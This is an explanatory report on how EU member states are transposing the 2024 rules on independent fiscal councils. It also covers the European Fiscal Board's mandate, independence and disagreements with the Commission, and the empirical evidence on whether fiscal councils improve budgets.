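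The delay gives small councils time to hire and train people, but it is long. Bulgaria's first plan runs from 2025 to 2028, and a second four-year plan would run to the end of 2032. The duty would therefore normally first apply to the third plan, and would miss even that one if the government submitted it before May 2032. At least some states could evidently have managed with an earlier date. In the first round, about half of the member states involved a council in some way, mostly by having it endorse or produce the macroeconomic forecast, and some councils assessed the plan without being asked.

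The capacity condition is more worrying than the start date, because nobody has yet defined sufficient capacity. The directive tells the Commission to report on the councils every five years "with a view to explore minimum standards". In its first report, in December 2025, the Commission said that judging capacity would require expert opinion and would have to take into account a council's resources, its safeguards and the quality of its work. The next report is due by the end of 2030, sixteen months before the duty begins. Until there is a standard, a government that does not want the opinion has some reason to keep its council weak.

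### The deadline of 31 December 2025

The European Commission's *Interim Progress Report on the implementation of Council Directive 2024/1265/EU* (July 2025) is based mainly on governments' answers to a March 2025 questionnaire about their progress. A third of states thought their law already contained most of the safeguards, and more than a third said they still had work to do. Very few had legislation on outside evaluations. More than a third said they had not finished transposing even the old tasks of checking forecasts and monitoring fiscal rules, perhaps because some were using the occasion to reorganise their institutions.

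The Commission judged progress on fiscal councils to be fairly advanced, since similar requirements had existed for years, but it generally found no clear timelines for the remaining steps.

The councils were less optimistic than the governments. Almost half of them believed that transposition had yet to begin, according to the *European Fiscal Monitor, Summer 2025* (2025), a survey by the councils' own network, the EU IFIs. This does not necessarily contradict the governments' answers, because a finance ministry that thinks existing law is good enough will count a requirement as met, while the council sees only that there is no bill.

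The European Commission's notes on individual countries give a better idea of what was holding things up:

- Czechia planned to change its law after the parliamentary election due in late 2025, with the new provisions applying from 2026. It was therefore planning to miss the deadline. Its existing law, by its own account, already covered appointments and most of the safeguards, but not outside evaluation.
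- Denmark thought that its laws and customs met most of the requirements. But its economics ministry admitted that the law's version of comply or explain was too narrow. Three of the Economic Councils' tasks, including monitoring the fiscal rules and attending hearings, rested on practice alone, and Denmark had no timeline for the tasks linked to the EU rules.
- Belgium had set up a working group of its federal, regional and community governments in March 2024, before the directive was even final. The slow formation of a federal government after the 2024 elections then delayed it. To apply Article 8a, Belgium intended to amend a cooperation agreement between these governments, although disputes over cooperation had already left its monitoring body short of members.

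Denmark shows why counting laws can mislead. Its government responds to the Economic Councils by tradition, so it could lack the relevant statute and still behave better than a government that has one. The forced move of the Danish secretariat to Jutland suggests why the Commission nevertheless wants such customs written into law.

According to the European Commission's fact sheets, states had adopted few if any of their planned changes by mid-October 2025, eleven weeks before the deadline. In a survey from 16 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, EU IFIs found that 11 councils were satisfied with progress, 12 saw some progress but not enough, and two saw none. Most said they had been strongly involved in the process, but four had no part in it.

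The European Fiscal Board's *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026), published in April, found much the same three months after the deadline. Some states had made a real effort, some had done the minimum, and some had apparently done nothing. In several countries the government had not published a draft, which the councils blamed on political hesitation or slow administration. Some councils had been consulted throughout, while others learned of the changes only when a bill reached parliament. Press coverage was mostly limited to occasional articles in specialist outlets.

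These findings come from the councils, which want stronger safeguards and more money, and the Board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, acknowledged that the Board has a stake too. Still, the councils should be reliable on questions of fact, such as whether a draft exists or whether a council was shown it beforehand. The description "minimalist" is more a matter of opinion. A government that copies the words "adequate and stable resources" into a statute and leaves the budget unchanged may well have transposed that clause correctly.

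The Board therefore wants attention to shift from the texts to whether governments apply them, starting with access to information. The European Commission had begun checking national laws by February 2026, according to its slides on the reform, *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026). The precedent is not encouraging. The European Court of Auditors found that the same check for the original directive was still unfinished in 2019, more than five years after that directive's deadline.

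### Bulgaria's late bill

Bulgaria regulates its fiscal council through an act of 21 April 2015, which came almost sixteen months after the original directive's deadline.

To apply the 2024 revision, Bulgaria set up two working groups, one for the fiscal council act and one for the general law on public finances. In spring 2025 it told the Commission that they would deliver draft laws by the end of the year. The directive required the laws to be in force by then, so drafts finished that late would have left parliament no time to pass them. The authorities gave no details of how they would apply the new requirements for the council. The group drafting the council's new rules was inside the finance ministry, which the council is supposed to check.

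A bill followed only in autumn 2026, at least eight months after the deadline. The delay mattered more by then because Bulgaria had joined the euro in January 2026 and become subject to the 2013 regulation. That regulation required an independent body to produce or endorse the forecast behind the 2027 budget, even if parliament had not updated the 2015 act. But the council still needed Bulgarian legislation to get a larger budget or a schedule of outside reviews.

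Bulgaria missed the deadline even though it had a council, a plan and people assigned to the work. Nothing in this sequence suggests open resistance to the directive. Evidently, a deadline in EU law does not make a fiscal council a high priority for a government.

### Bringing the 2013 regulation into line

The 2024 reform left Regulation 473/2013 unchanged, so euro-area councils have had to follow two sets of rules that are not fully consistent. The Commission proposed amendments on 2 October 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2025) sets out the negotiating position that member states' ambassadors agreed on 10 December. The Council and the Parliament met for talks in May 2026.

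Parliament approved the resulting deal on 6 October 2026 by 450 votes to 135, with 75 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Anpassning av äldre förordningar om EU:s ekonomiska styrning till reformen från 2024*, a Swedish-language page on the vote. Under the ordinary procedure, the Council must formally adopt the text before it can become law.

The amendments remove provisions that the 2024 reform made redundant, along with some reporting duties. They also replace references to the old yearly programmes with references to the multi-year plans. Votemap describes the package as adaptation and simplification, with no new fiscal rules.

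Article 5 needs this kind of repair because it still refers to the medium-term objective. Its other function, monitoring national fiscal rules, now also appears in Article 8a, so even repealing Article 5 entirely would leave every state obliged to have its rules monitored. But Article 5 is in a regulation, which applies directly, while Article 8a is in a directive, which works through national legislation. If Article 5 were repealed, the council in a country that was late in transposing the directive would lose the firmer of its two legal bases.

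## What the European Fiscal Board does and how independent it is

National fiscal councils each check their own government, and the Commission checks the same governments against EU rules. Since 2016, the European Fiscal Board (EFB) has had the regular task of checking how the Commission does this, a task no expert body had before. The EFB's five members work part-time, with a small secretariat inside the Commission.

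### How the Commission came to create its own critic

In June 2015 the presidents of the Commission, the European Council, the Eurogroup (the euro area's finance ministers), the European Central Bank and the European Parliament published a plan for completing the monetary union. This Five Presidents' Report proposed an advisory fiscal board. According to the European Court of Auditors, the board was to coordinate the national fiscal councils and meet the same standard of independence. It would give opinions on national budgets whenever it saw a need, and the Commission would have to explain any departure from its views.

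The Commission set up the EFB by its own decision that October and left much of this out. The EFB was to cooperate with the national councils, not coordinate them. The decision did not give it the task of judging national draft budgets or require the Commission to answer it.

Some governments had wanted a stronger body. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the Dutch finance minister, had signed the Five Presidents' Report as president of the Eurogroup. He wanted a board outside the Commission that would assess draft budgets before the Commission gave its political opinion. His German colleague Wolfgang Schäuble wanted a separate institution to take over all the Commission's tasks that call for impartial judgement, but neither minister could veto a Commission decision.

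Tesche (2021) argues in *The European Fiscal Board* that the Commission created the board to protect its own authority. During the debt crisis, governments had set up new bodies beyond the Commission's control, such as the European Stability Mechanism, and they might have set up a separate fiscal watchdog next. A board that the Commission housed and paid for made that less likely. This theory fits the way the Commission narrowed the board's mandate. But the Commission also asked the board to review the Commission's own work, which it would hardly have done if it wanted only a compliant adviser. Governments also had a chance to move the EFB elsewhere in 2024 and didn't take it.

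The first members took office in October 2016 under Niels Thygesen, a Danish economist. In 2019 the Commission renewed all five for a second three-year term, which should have ended in October 2022. Their mandate ran until 19 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *Call for expressions of interest* (2024). This two-year overrun suggests that the Commission, which writes the rules for the board that monitors it, can also apply those rules loosely.

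That became harder with the 2024 reform. Article 24 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) put the EFB's tasks, size, terms of office and independence into legislation, so the Commission can no longer change them alone. In July 2024 the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2115* (2024) replaced the decision of 2015 and filled in the details. The EFB has five tasks:

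- evaluate, after the event but in good time, how the EU's fiscal rules have worked in practice;
- advise on the right fiscal stance for the euro area and on national stances that fit it within the rules;
- advise on applying the Stability and Growth Pact if the Commission or the Council asks, including on whether to extend the general escape clause, which loosens the rules for all states in a severe downturn;
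- cooperate closely with national fiscal councils;
- suggest changes to the rules.

Only the third task depends on a request. For the others, the EFB can choose its own moment.

### Advice in summer, criticism in autumn

The EFB publishes its advice on the next year's fiscal stance in June or July. The fiscal stance is how much governments' budget decisions add to or reduce total spending in the economy, excluding the automatic effects of the economic cycle on budgets. The euro area's stance is the sum of the national stances, so it can hide large differences between countries.

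Suppose the euro area had only two members, a low-debt country with a GDP of €600 billion and a high-debt country with a GDP of €400 billion. If the low-debt country loosens its budget by €3 billion and the high-debt country tightens by €4 billion, the combined fiscal stance is a tightening of €1 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. If the low-debt country instead tightens by €3 billion and the high-debt country loosens by €2 billion, the combined stance is the same, but the country borrowing more is now the one less able to afford it.

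Marco Buti, a senior Commission economist whom Tesche quotes, thought that something like this had happened, and that when the euro area reached a broadly acceptable total, the wrong countries were doing the borrowing. The EFB therefore also says which countries should act. In July 2024 it recommended a sizeable tightening for 2025, mainly in Belgium, Greece, Spain, France and Italy, as Agence Europe's *‘European Fiscal Board’ recommends significant efforts to consolidate public finances* reported. For 2026 the European Fiscal Board (2025) called for restraint everywhere except in defence.

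Germany and the Netherlands reject the idea of a euro-area fiscal stance. They suspect that it is a way of steering national budgets from Brussels, and they doubt that extra spending in one country helps its neighbours much. However, the EFB can only advise, and a government with room to spend can ignore it. The stance was included in the mandate partly to reassure countries such as Italy, which feared that the EFB would be one more instrument of austerity. Advising on the stance allowed the EFB to recommend more spending as well as less.

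In autumn the EFB publishes its annual report on how the Commission, the Council and governments applied the rules in the previous year. The delay makes its criticism easy to dismiss. In 2018 the EFB found that the stance the Commission had recommended in autumn 2016 had been wrong, because the recovery was stronger than expected. The Commission could fairly reply that it didn't have those figures in 2016. Earlier criticism would avoid this problem, but a government could then pick whichever current assessment suited it better, the Commission's or the EFB's. The EFB has nevertheless moved towards earlier assessments. In 2026 it reported on national spending plans in March and September, and surveyed the slow transposition of the revised directive in April.

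### Proposals for reform

The EFB also argues for different rules in its reports. In 2018 it proposed a simpler set, built on a debt ceiling of 60% of GDP and a rule for bringing debt down towards it. The proposal included stronger sanctions and would have replaced the many existing exceptions with a single escape clause.

The following year Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, asked the EFB to assess the six-pack and two-pack, the EU laws of 2011 and 2013. Thygesen presented the result to finance ministers in Helsinki in September 2019. Most ministers liked the idea of simpler rules, but few wanted to reopen the legislation, and the French minister, Bruno Le Maire, warned of a long and uncertain debate. The Commission's own review followed in February 2020 and drew on the EFB's recommendations.

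Tesche takes this as a sign that the Commission can use the EFB for its own ends. The EFB's assessment let the Commission find out what ministers would accept before committing itself. The EFB has also long favoured a common euro-area budget for absorbing shocks, which the Commission wants too. But many economists outside Brussels have argued for the same thing, so this agreement is weak evidence about the EFB's independence, and the cases where it disagrees with the Commission are more informative.

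### Two public scorecards

The EFB's secretariat also keeps two databases that anyone can download. The EFB's *Compliance Tracker*, run since 2019, measures whether each state's figures met the four main EU rules in each year since 1998. It does not account for exceptions or political judgement, so a state can breach the rules numerically even when the Commission and the Council consider it legally compliant.

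The table applies the tests in force from 2025 to an invented country. The structural primary balance is the structural balance without interest payments.

| Rule | Test from 2025 | Invented country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | At most 3% of GDP, or up to 0.5 points more for one year only | 3.3%, for the first time | Pass |
| Debt | At most 60% of GDP; otherwise falling by 0.5 points a year, or by 1 point if above 90% | Falls from 95% to 94.4% | Fail |
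| Structural balance | Structural deficit at most 1.5% of GDP, or structural primary balance improving by 0.4 points (0.25 with an extended adjustment period) | Structural deficit of 2.0%, improvement of 0.3 points | Fail, or pass with an extended period |
| Spending | Net spending grows no faster than the Council's limit | Grows by 3%, limit is 3% | Pass |

With the usual four years to adjust, the country passes two of the four tests and scores 50%. If it has negotiated a longer period, the same budget scores 75%. Political bargaining can still affect the tracker's scores, partly because the Council also sets the spending limit.

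States have complied with the fiscal rules in only a little over half of all cases since 1998. In 2007, more than 80% of states met the deficit and debt rules, but far fewer met the two tests meant to adjust for the economic cycle. An outsider who looked only at the deficit and debt figures would have thought most budgets were safe a year before the financial crisis.

The European Fiscal Board's *Forecast Tracker*, which dates from 2025, compares forecasts with what happened. It covers the Commission's own projections and those behind national budgets, with data from 2001. The error for a year is

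error = result recorded the following spring − forecast made the year before.

Suppose a ministry forecasts growth of 1.5% four years running, and growth turns out to be 0.5%, 2.5%, 1.0% and 1.0%. The errors are −1.0, +1.0, −0.5 and −0.5 points. Their average, the mean error, is −0.25, so the forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Because the large misses of the first two years cancel out in the mean, the tracker also gives the average size of the errors regardless of sign, here 0.75. It also gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, here about 0.79. A few very large mistakes raise this figure more than they raise the average size.

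A national council can use these figures to see whether its ministry's forecasts are unusually optimistic by European standards. The tracker also covers the Commission's forecasts, so a secretariat paid by the Commission keeps a public record of the Commission's forecast errors.

### Independence, part by part

The EU now requires stronger safeguards for national fiscal councils than it gives the EFB. The table compares the safeguards that Article 8a of the revised directive requires for national councils with those the EFB has.

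| | National councils | EFB |
|---|---|---|
| May take instructions | No | No |
| Who appoints members | National law decides, by a transparent procedure | The Commission, after consulting Parliament and the Council |
| Resources | Adequate and stable | No guarantee |
| Access to information | Adequate and timely | By agreement with Commission departments |
| Duty to comply or explain | Yes, within two months | None |
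| Regular outside evaluation | Yes | Not required |
| Publication | Free to publish in good time | Must publish all reports and advice |

Commission officials interview and shortlist candidates for the Board. The Commission then sends the names to Parliament and the Council, asks for their views within a month, and decides whom to appoint. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto a candidate. The Court of Auditors noted in 2019 that nothing restricted the grounds for dismissing a member, and neither of the 2024 texts adds such a restriction.

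The Commission can weaken the EFB by being slow to appoint its members. It published the call for new members on 7 August 2024, about ten weeks before the old mandate ran out, and gave applicants 45 working days. Interviews and a month's consultation still had to follow, so it could not have had successors ready in time. It appointed them on 16 April 2025, leaving the EFB without members for almost six months while the EU was deciding on the first spending plans under the new rules. There is no sign that anyone intended this gap.

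**Part-time members.** The European Commission expects the chair to work about 40 days a year and the other four members about 20 each. Together that makes

40 + 4 × 20 = 120 days,

or a little over half of one full-time job. The EFB normally meets once a month. If a meeting takes a day, an ordinary member has eight days left in the year for reading and drafting. The secretariat must therefore do most of the analysis, and its independence matters at least as much as the members'.

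One advantage of part-time work is that the members don't rely on the Commission for their living. Pieter Hasekamp, chair since 2025, directs the Dutch CPB. Lucía Rodríguez sits on the board of the Bank of Spain, and Eckhard Janeba is a professor in Mannheim. Benedicta Marzinotto teaches economic policy at the University of Udine, and George Kopits, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, was the first chair of Hungary's fiscal council. But outside jobs also create conflicts of interest. The CPB produces the forecast behind the Dutch budget, and the EFB may have to judge how the Commission treated that budget. A member with a conflict must tell the chair, who can exclude them from the work. If the chair has a conflict, the other members must deal with it.

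In 2019 the EFB's secretariat had a head, five economists and one assistant, about as many people as a typical national council. It takes instructions only from the EFB but is administratively part of the Commission's Secretariat-General. The Commission appoints the head of the secretariat after consulting the EFB's chair, or without consulting anyone if there is no chair. Some of the staff are Commission officials who may next work in a department they have recently criticised.

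The EFB had no budget of its own when the auditors examined it. A Commission vice-president's office paid for the members' pay and travel from its budget, and the Secretariat-General covered the secretariat's expenses. Tesche puts the EFB's budget for 2017 at €0.7 million and notes that nothing protected it from cuts. The 2024 decision still limits travel expenses to the money the Commission has set aside.

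According to the European Fiscal Board's page of questions and answers, the secretariat is attached to the Commission for practical reasons, such as access to the same data, and the EFB itself is fully autonomous. The point about data has some merit, since many national councils complain that ministries send figures late, and an office inside the Commission may have less trouble. But data access doesn't require the EFB's money and promotions to come from the institution it reviews.

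**Publication and reply.** The duty to publish is probably the EFB's best protection, because the Commission cannot suppress a critical report and anyone can see if the EFB stops publishing. But the Commission can ignore the reports. When the European Ombudsman raised this, a Commission vice-president replied that national councils check whether governments follow fiscal rules, whereas the EFB doesn't monitor the EU's budget and is only an adviser. That is accurate about the EU budget but beside the point, because the EFB does monitor how the Commission applies the rules to member states' budgets.

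In the auditors' 2019 survey of national councils, 87% rated the EFB's analysis as good, but 53% thought the board's independence was limited. The auditors found its opinions independent, but credited this to the board's members rather than its set-up. Finance ministers agreed in the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the ECA's special report no 22/2019* that the opinions were independent and that the set-up could be improved. All five people then on the board have since left, so their successors' behaviour is a fairly good test of whether its independence depended on them.

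### Three disagreements with the Commission

In October 2025, six months after it was appointed, the new board published its first annual report, which covered 2024. The European Fiscal Board (2025) found a "fiscal surveillance gap" that year. Although conditions were good, governments put unexpected revenue and the savings from ending energy support into current spending, and deficits fell by less than forecast. According to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*, the Commission had relaxed its supervision during the changeover to new rules, even though the old ones still applied.

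The EFB also criticised the Commission for negotiating the first multi-year plans separately with each government and with little transparency. Such talks weaken peer pressure among governments, because finance ministers cannot easily tell whether another country got a better deal.

Hasekamp presented the report to the commissioners on 16 October, before it was made public, and one of them, Valdis Dombrovskis, gave the main speech at the EFB's conference in November. But the 2024 accounts were closed by then, so the Commission could at most do better next time. Nor could the EFB have warned the Commission in the last ten weeks of 2024, because it had no members then.

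The second disagreement concerned budgets still in progress. In March 2026 the European Fiscal Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* called the Commission's way of judging compliance "mechanical". The Commission labels each draft budget according to whether spending stays on the agreed path, and the EFB found the labels hard to interpret without further explanation. It also saw early signs that some states were raising spending when growth beat expectations and cutting it when growth fell short, which makes booms and slumps more extreme.

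The Commission's approach is defensible. Critics had complained for years that it used too much discretion and was too lenient with large countries, and a mechanical reading is the obvious remedy. The Commission kept the labels and used them again in November 2026.

In June 2026 the European Fiscal Board criticised a Commission proposal for allowing too much fiscal flexibility. The Commission wanted to widen the defence escape clause in response to the jump in energy prices. According to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*, the 17 states then using the clause could spend part of their extra fiscal room, up to 0.6% of GDP over 2026 to 2028, on reducing dependence on fossil fuels. In an economy of €1,000 billion, that is €6 billion. States that had already used their whole allowance, such as Estonia and Latvia, could exceed it within limits.

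The European Fiscal Board (2026) objected on 10 June, while this was still a proposal. It expected governments to stretch the new flexibility, as they had in 2022 and 2023, when broad energy subsidies lasted longer than the high prices. It also worried about the precedent, because governments may conclude that they never have to choose if every crisis brings a new exemption. It advised governments to stay on the agreed paths in 2027. Those paths implied a tightening of 0.5% of GDP, but the EFB expected a loosening of 0.2%, only a small part of it due to defence.

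The Commission had some good arguments for applying the clause to energy spending. Hasekamp said that the shock called for "transformation, not stimulus", and spending to reduce dependence on imported fuel is arguably transformation. Emergency support had so far come to 0.1% of EU GDP, compared with 2.2% in 2022. The EFB had also accepted, on conditions, the use of the same clause for defence in 2025. Hasekamp replied that defence had been a clear emergency and that the case for energy was less obvious. The rules did not require the Commission to respond to him or change its proposal.

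The EFB called the Commission too mechanical in March and too flexible in June. The two complaints are consistent if the EFB wants the Commission to use more judgement in reading the figures and make fewer changes to the limits themselves. The EFB can clearly criticise its host, and it continued to do so after all its members were replaced. It is much harder to show whether the Commission acts differently as a result.

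### What happens when a national council is in trouble

Despite its name, the EFB has no authority over the national councils. It cannot inspect them, give them instructions or overrule their opinions, and a council that is short of money or data has no right of appeal to it.

National fiscal councils were wary when the Five Presidents proposed that the EFB should coordinate them. Many were only a few years old and still trying to convince their own public that they were independent. They feared that they would appear to be controlled from Brussels, especially under a board whose staff came from the Commission. In 2015 they warned that the EFB must not undermine their role. They had become more receptive by October 2016. The day after the Commission appointed the board's first members, the Network of EU IFIs announced that it was ready to cooperate.

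The Network of EU IFIs is a separate body that the councils run themselves. It is easily confused with a group of nearly the same name that the Commission set up in 2013 and chairs, and to which the EFB also belongs. The network describes itself as a platform for exchanging views and pooling resources. It surveys its members, runs working groups and publishes joint positions, and in 2019 it announced that its secretariat would move to a think tank in Brussels. It also lobbies the EU. In December 2024 its chair, Cavallari, wrote to Dombrovskis, who had just taken office as economy commissioner, asking the EU to protect the councils' independence, access to information and resources (Cavallari, 2024).

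The Danish case shows the extent of such help. The Network of EU IFIs published its *Statement on the Danish Economic Council* (2018) on 27 February, soon after the government decided to move the Economic Councils' secretariat to Horsens. The network said the move undermined the body's autonomy and repeated its call for an effective system of protection.

A week later the European Fiscal Board (2018) added its own statement, which accepted that the government was relocating thousands of jobs and had not singled the economists out. But the Board said that very few of the nearly 40 staff were likely to move to Horsens, that specialists would be hard to recruit there, and that the people they needed to talk to would still be in Copenhagen. It also noted that the Commission had judged Denmark compliant with the Fiscal Compact before the relocation decision. It asked the government to look for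 a way to keep the secretariat near the capital.

The Danish Ministry for Economic Affairs and the Interior replied to the network that the secretariat would move, as part of an effort to keep all parts of the country viable. It added that the previous government had already moved 3,900 jobs. The move went ahead, and the staff has since shrunk from nearly 40 to fewer than 30, though the two figures may count people differently.

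Two European bodies took the council's side within weeks, but their support did not change the outcome. Publicity works best against a government that is embarrassed by what it is doing, and the Danish government was defending a popular policy. Publicity may do even less against a government that sets out to weaken its council. Tesche thinks such a government will always succeed in the end and cites Hungary, where Kopits chaired the first council.

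A council in this position today could also argue that the government is breaching Article 8a. Neither the network nor the EFB could take the case to court, because that is the Commission's job, but they could supply evidence that a small council might struggle to collect alone, such as staff losses, late data or comparisons with other countries. In 2016 the network asked for the Commission to check the councils' working conditions regularly and raise problems in the EU's yearly recommendations to each state.

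### Should there be a stronger body at the centre?

One argument for an independent board is consistency, because the councils and the Commission sometimes judge the same budget differently. Xavier Debrun, a former member of the EFB, calls this a cacophony of voices and argues for more coordination on methods. Under Dijsselbloem's plan, an independent board would assess each draft budget first, which would also let everyone distinguish the economic analysis from the Commission's political judgment.

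In 2016, Claeys, Darvas and Leandro made the most far-reaching proposal, for a European Fiscal Council with wide discretion that would answer to the European Parliament. The heads of the national councils would sit on it alongside an executive board. This would address one of the national councils' main objections, since they would help make its decisions instead of just receiving them.

Proposals for a more powerful European Fiscal Board conflict with the EU treaty that gives the Commission and the Council their roles in budget supervision. An expert board that took binding decisions would intrude on both. It would also be hard to justify democratically. Voters can remove the ministers who sit in the Council, and a national fiscal council works alongside a parliament and a press that follow the same budget, but there is no comparable fiscal debate among voters at the European level.

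A central board would also face a practical problem. If its secretariat had five economists, each would have to cover more than five countries and would know less about any of them than the national council does. The board could hire more economists, but unless it drew on the national councils, much of its work would repeat theirs.

A more modest idea is for the EFB to review national councils against agreed minimum standards. But the EFB itself falls short of such standards, and the OECD, which is not part of the EU, already carries out such reviews. National councils would also have little reason to accept a reviewer whose funding is less secure than their own.

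Giving the EFB more independence would be much easier than giving it more power. It could have its own budget line, for example, without gaining any power to make decisions. In 2019 the auditors recommended that the Commission commit itself to "comply or explain", which would need no treaty change. The Commission left this duty out when it rewrote the EFB's founding decision in July 2024, three months after the Council had imposed the same duty on all 27 national governments.

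## Whether fiscal councils change budgets

Lane, of the European Central Bank, argued for fiscal councils at the European Fiscal Board's tenth anniversary event in Brussels on 4 December 2026. He cited three studies that link councils to less optimistic budget forecasts, smaller deficits, and budgets that do less to amplify booms and slumps. The same day, The Irish Times' *Borrowing to save* (2026) reported that Ireland's government would soon have to borrow the money it had committed to saving, although the country's fiscal council had been warning about government spending for months.

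Each study uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate the average difference between budgets in countries and years with a fiscal council and budgets in those without one, holding other measured factors, such as debt, constant. Whether the councils caused that difference depends on which other factors the regression left out.

### Results against plans

Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, compared governments' budget plans with the results. Their regressions on councils cover 27 countries (today's EU members without Croatia but with Britain) from 2000 to 2018. For each budget year, they subtracted the balance the government had forecast the year before from the balance it reported the year after, so a positive number means the balance was better than planned.

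The average error across all the countries was close to zero, so EU governments as a whole did not consistently promise too much, contrary to the usual view. Greece's plans were too optimistic by about 2% of GDP a year, while Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by about 1.75%.

Among countries with similar debt, fiscal rules, politics and growth surprises, budget results compared with plans were better by 0.585% of GDP where a council was in place. That is nearly €6 billion in an economy of €1,000 billion. The ranges in the table are based on the standard errors that Beetsma and colleagues report. If a range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

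| What the regression compares | Difference, % of GDP | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Balance against plan, with any council | +0.59 | 0.20 to 0.97 |
| The same, for a council that produces or assesses the growth forecast | +0.22 | −0.14 to 0.57 |
| The same, for such a council with high media impact | +0.53 | 0.16 to 0.89 |
| Revenue against plan, with any council | +0.40 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
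| Spending against plan, with any council | −0.16 | −0.68 to 0.37 |

About 70% of the difference comes from revenue, and there is no clear sign that governments with a council stick more closely to their spending plans. EU law never required councils to check revenue forecasts. So the difference probably reflects the councils' wider scrutiny or the habits of countries that have councils, not just the duty to endorse growth forecasts.

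A government can also make its forecasts more accurate without reducing its deficit. Suppose it forecasts a deficit of 2.0% of GDP and ends up with 2.5%. The next year, with a council watching, it forecasts 2.5% and the deficit is again 2.5%, so the error disappears but the deficit doesn't shrink. The more accurate forecast is useful to parliament, but a study of forecast errors can't distinguish this from a real cut in borrowing.

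### Deficits, booms and slumps

The second study on Lane's slide, a 2022 paper by Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean, examines deficits directly. It covers 27 EU countries from 2000 to 2019 and controls for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. Suppose country A cuts its deficit from 4% of GDP to 2% after setting up a council, while country B, which has none, goes from 3% to 1.5%. A improved by 2 points and B by 1.5, so the council's estimated effect is the difference, 0.5 points. In Lane's chart, the estimated effect of a council is between 0.5 and 0.9 points of GDP, both for the ordinary balance and for the balance adjusted for the economic cycle.

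In a country with a deficit of 3% of GDP, an effect that large would remove between a sixth and nearly a third of the deficit.

The third study, *Do fiscal councils reduce fiscal policy procyclicality?* (Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis, 2024), examines what governments do in good times. Fiscal policy is procyclical if the government cuts taxes or raises spending in a boom and does the reverse in a slump, which makes both more extreme. The study covers 35 advanced economies between 1990 and 2020. It measures how the budget balance, excluding interest payments and the automatic effects of the economic cycle, changes when output rises by 1% relative to the level the economy can sustain. If the balance falls by 0.1% of GDP, for example, the government of a €1,000 billion economy has added €1 billion in spending or tax cuts when the economy had less need of support.

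In *The reform of the EU fiscal framework*, Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis (2022) summarise their research, which found that when the economy ran above its sustainable level, the budget balance fell where there was no fiscal council and rose very slightly where there was one. Both responses were small. Lane's chart of the results has a scale from −0.20 to +0.15, so even in an economy running 3% above its sustainable level, the balance would change by less than 0.6% of GDP.

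Who appoints the council seems to matter too. Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis found some evidence that policy is less procyclical when parliament appoints the members than when the government does, though their evidence for a broad remit and strong independence is firmer. Parliaments that appoint council members may also scrutinize the budget more closely, and that scrutiny could explain the difference. EU law does not specify who should appoint members, so if parliamentary appointment does help, the mandate omits one of the more useful features a council could have.

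A companion study by the same economists estimated how often governments begin to repair their finances and how often they succeed. A council with a broad remit raised the probability of starting by about 9% and of succeeding by about 14%. A council with strong independence and accountability raised the probability of starting by about 8% and of succeeding by about 7%.

### What else changed at the same time

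Most of the new councils opened within a few years of each other, when governments were also writing balanced-budget rules into national law. From 2011 governments had to send their plans to Brussels in April instead of the autumn. Several accepted loans that required them to cut their deficits, and a government that bond investors had just stopped trusting would have had to cut with or without a council.

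Comparing countries within the same year removes the effect of a shock that hits all of them equally, but does little about one that hits hardest in countries about to create a council. The studies address different parts of this problem. According to Lane's list of what each regression includes, those of Beetsma and Capraru control for the strength of fiscal rules but not for government borrowing costs, while that of Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis does the reverse. Lane lists loan programmes for none of the three.

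A few extreme years can also make councils look good. Greece missed its forecast balance by 9.8% of GDP in 2009 and Ireland by 20.8% in 2010, when it was rescuing its banks. Neither country yet had the council that its lenders later asked for, so both disasters count as years without one. If 300 of the 432 observations in Beetsma's regression were years without a council, these two alone would lower that group's average by

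(9.8 + 20.8) / 300 = 0.10% of GDP,

or about a sixth of the estimated effect. The regression's other variables would absorb part of this, but no council could have prevented the Irish bank rescue by opening a year earlier.

Causation may also run from good budgets to good councils. A finance minister who intends to be careful has little to fear from a watchdog and may give it money, data and a broad remit. The two would then appear together because the same minister wanted both. Controlling for permanent differences between countries helps if the Dutch, say, have always been careful, but not if a crisis leads a previously careless country both to budget carefully and to set up a council.

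Beetsma and colleagues could not even remove the permanent differences between countries when they tested for councils, because too few countries gained or lost one during the period they studied. They warn that the result should therefore be read with care. In their other findings, higher debt went with worse results than planned, but with better results than planned once permanent differences were removed. If the estimate for debt can change sign, the one for councils could plausibly shrink a good deal.

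Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis made the most serious attempt to deal with the problem in the companion study. They first estimated how likely each country was to have a strong council, given its other characteristics. They then gave more weight to surprising cases, such as a country that had a strong council when similar countries did not. The effects remained after this correction, but it accounts only for characteristics in the data, which don't include a minister's resolve.

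All three teams also had some connection with the bodies they studied. Beetsma was a member of the European Fiscal Board, and two co-authors worked in its secretariat. Romania's fiscal council published the first version of Capraru's paper. Tagkalakis sat on the scientific committee of the Greek parliament's budget office. It would help if a few economists who expected to find no effect had also tested for one. But these connections are no reason to reject the results, and Beetsma's team pointed out the main weakness of its own estimate.

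Gorčák and Šaroch (2022), in *Fiscal Councils in EU Member States*, similarly concluded that councils limit deficit bias, after estimating how governments' deliberate budget decisions respond to conditions such as debt and the economic cycle. They found that the most useful tasks were monitoring fiscal rules and endorsing forecasts, both of which are in the EU's mandate. But they also found that councils and numerical rules complement each other. If the two work best together and were introduced together, it is hard to tell how much a council would achieve alone.

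### Mandated councils and home-grown ones

Even convincing evidence that fiscal councils change budgets on average would not settle whether the EU should require them. The average includes the Dutch CPB and the Danish Economic Councils, which their countries created and kept for their own reasons. The case for a mandate depends on the effect of councils that exist only because the law requires them.

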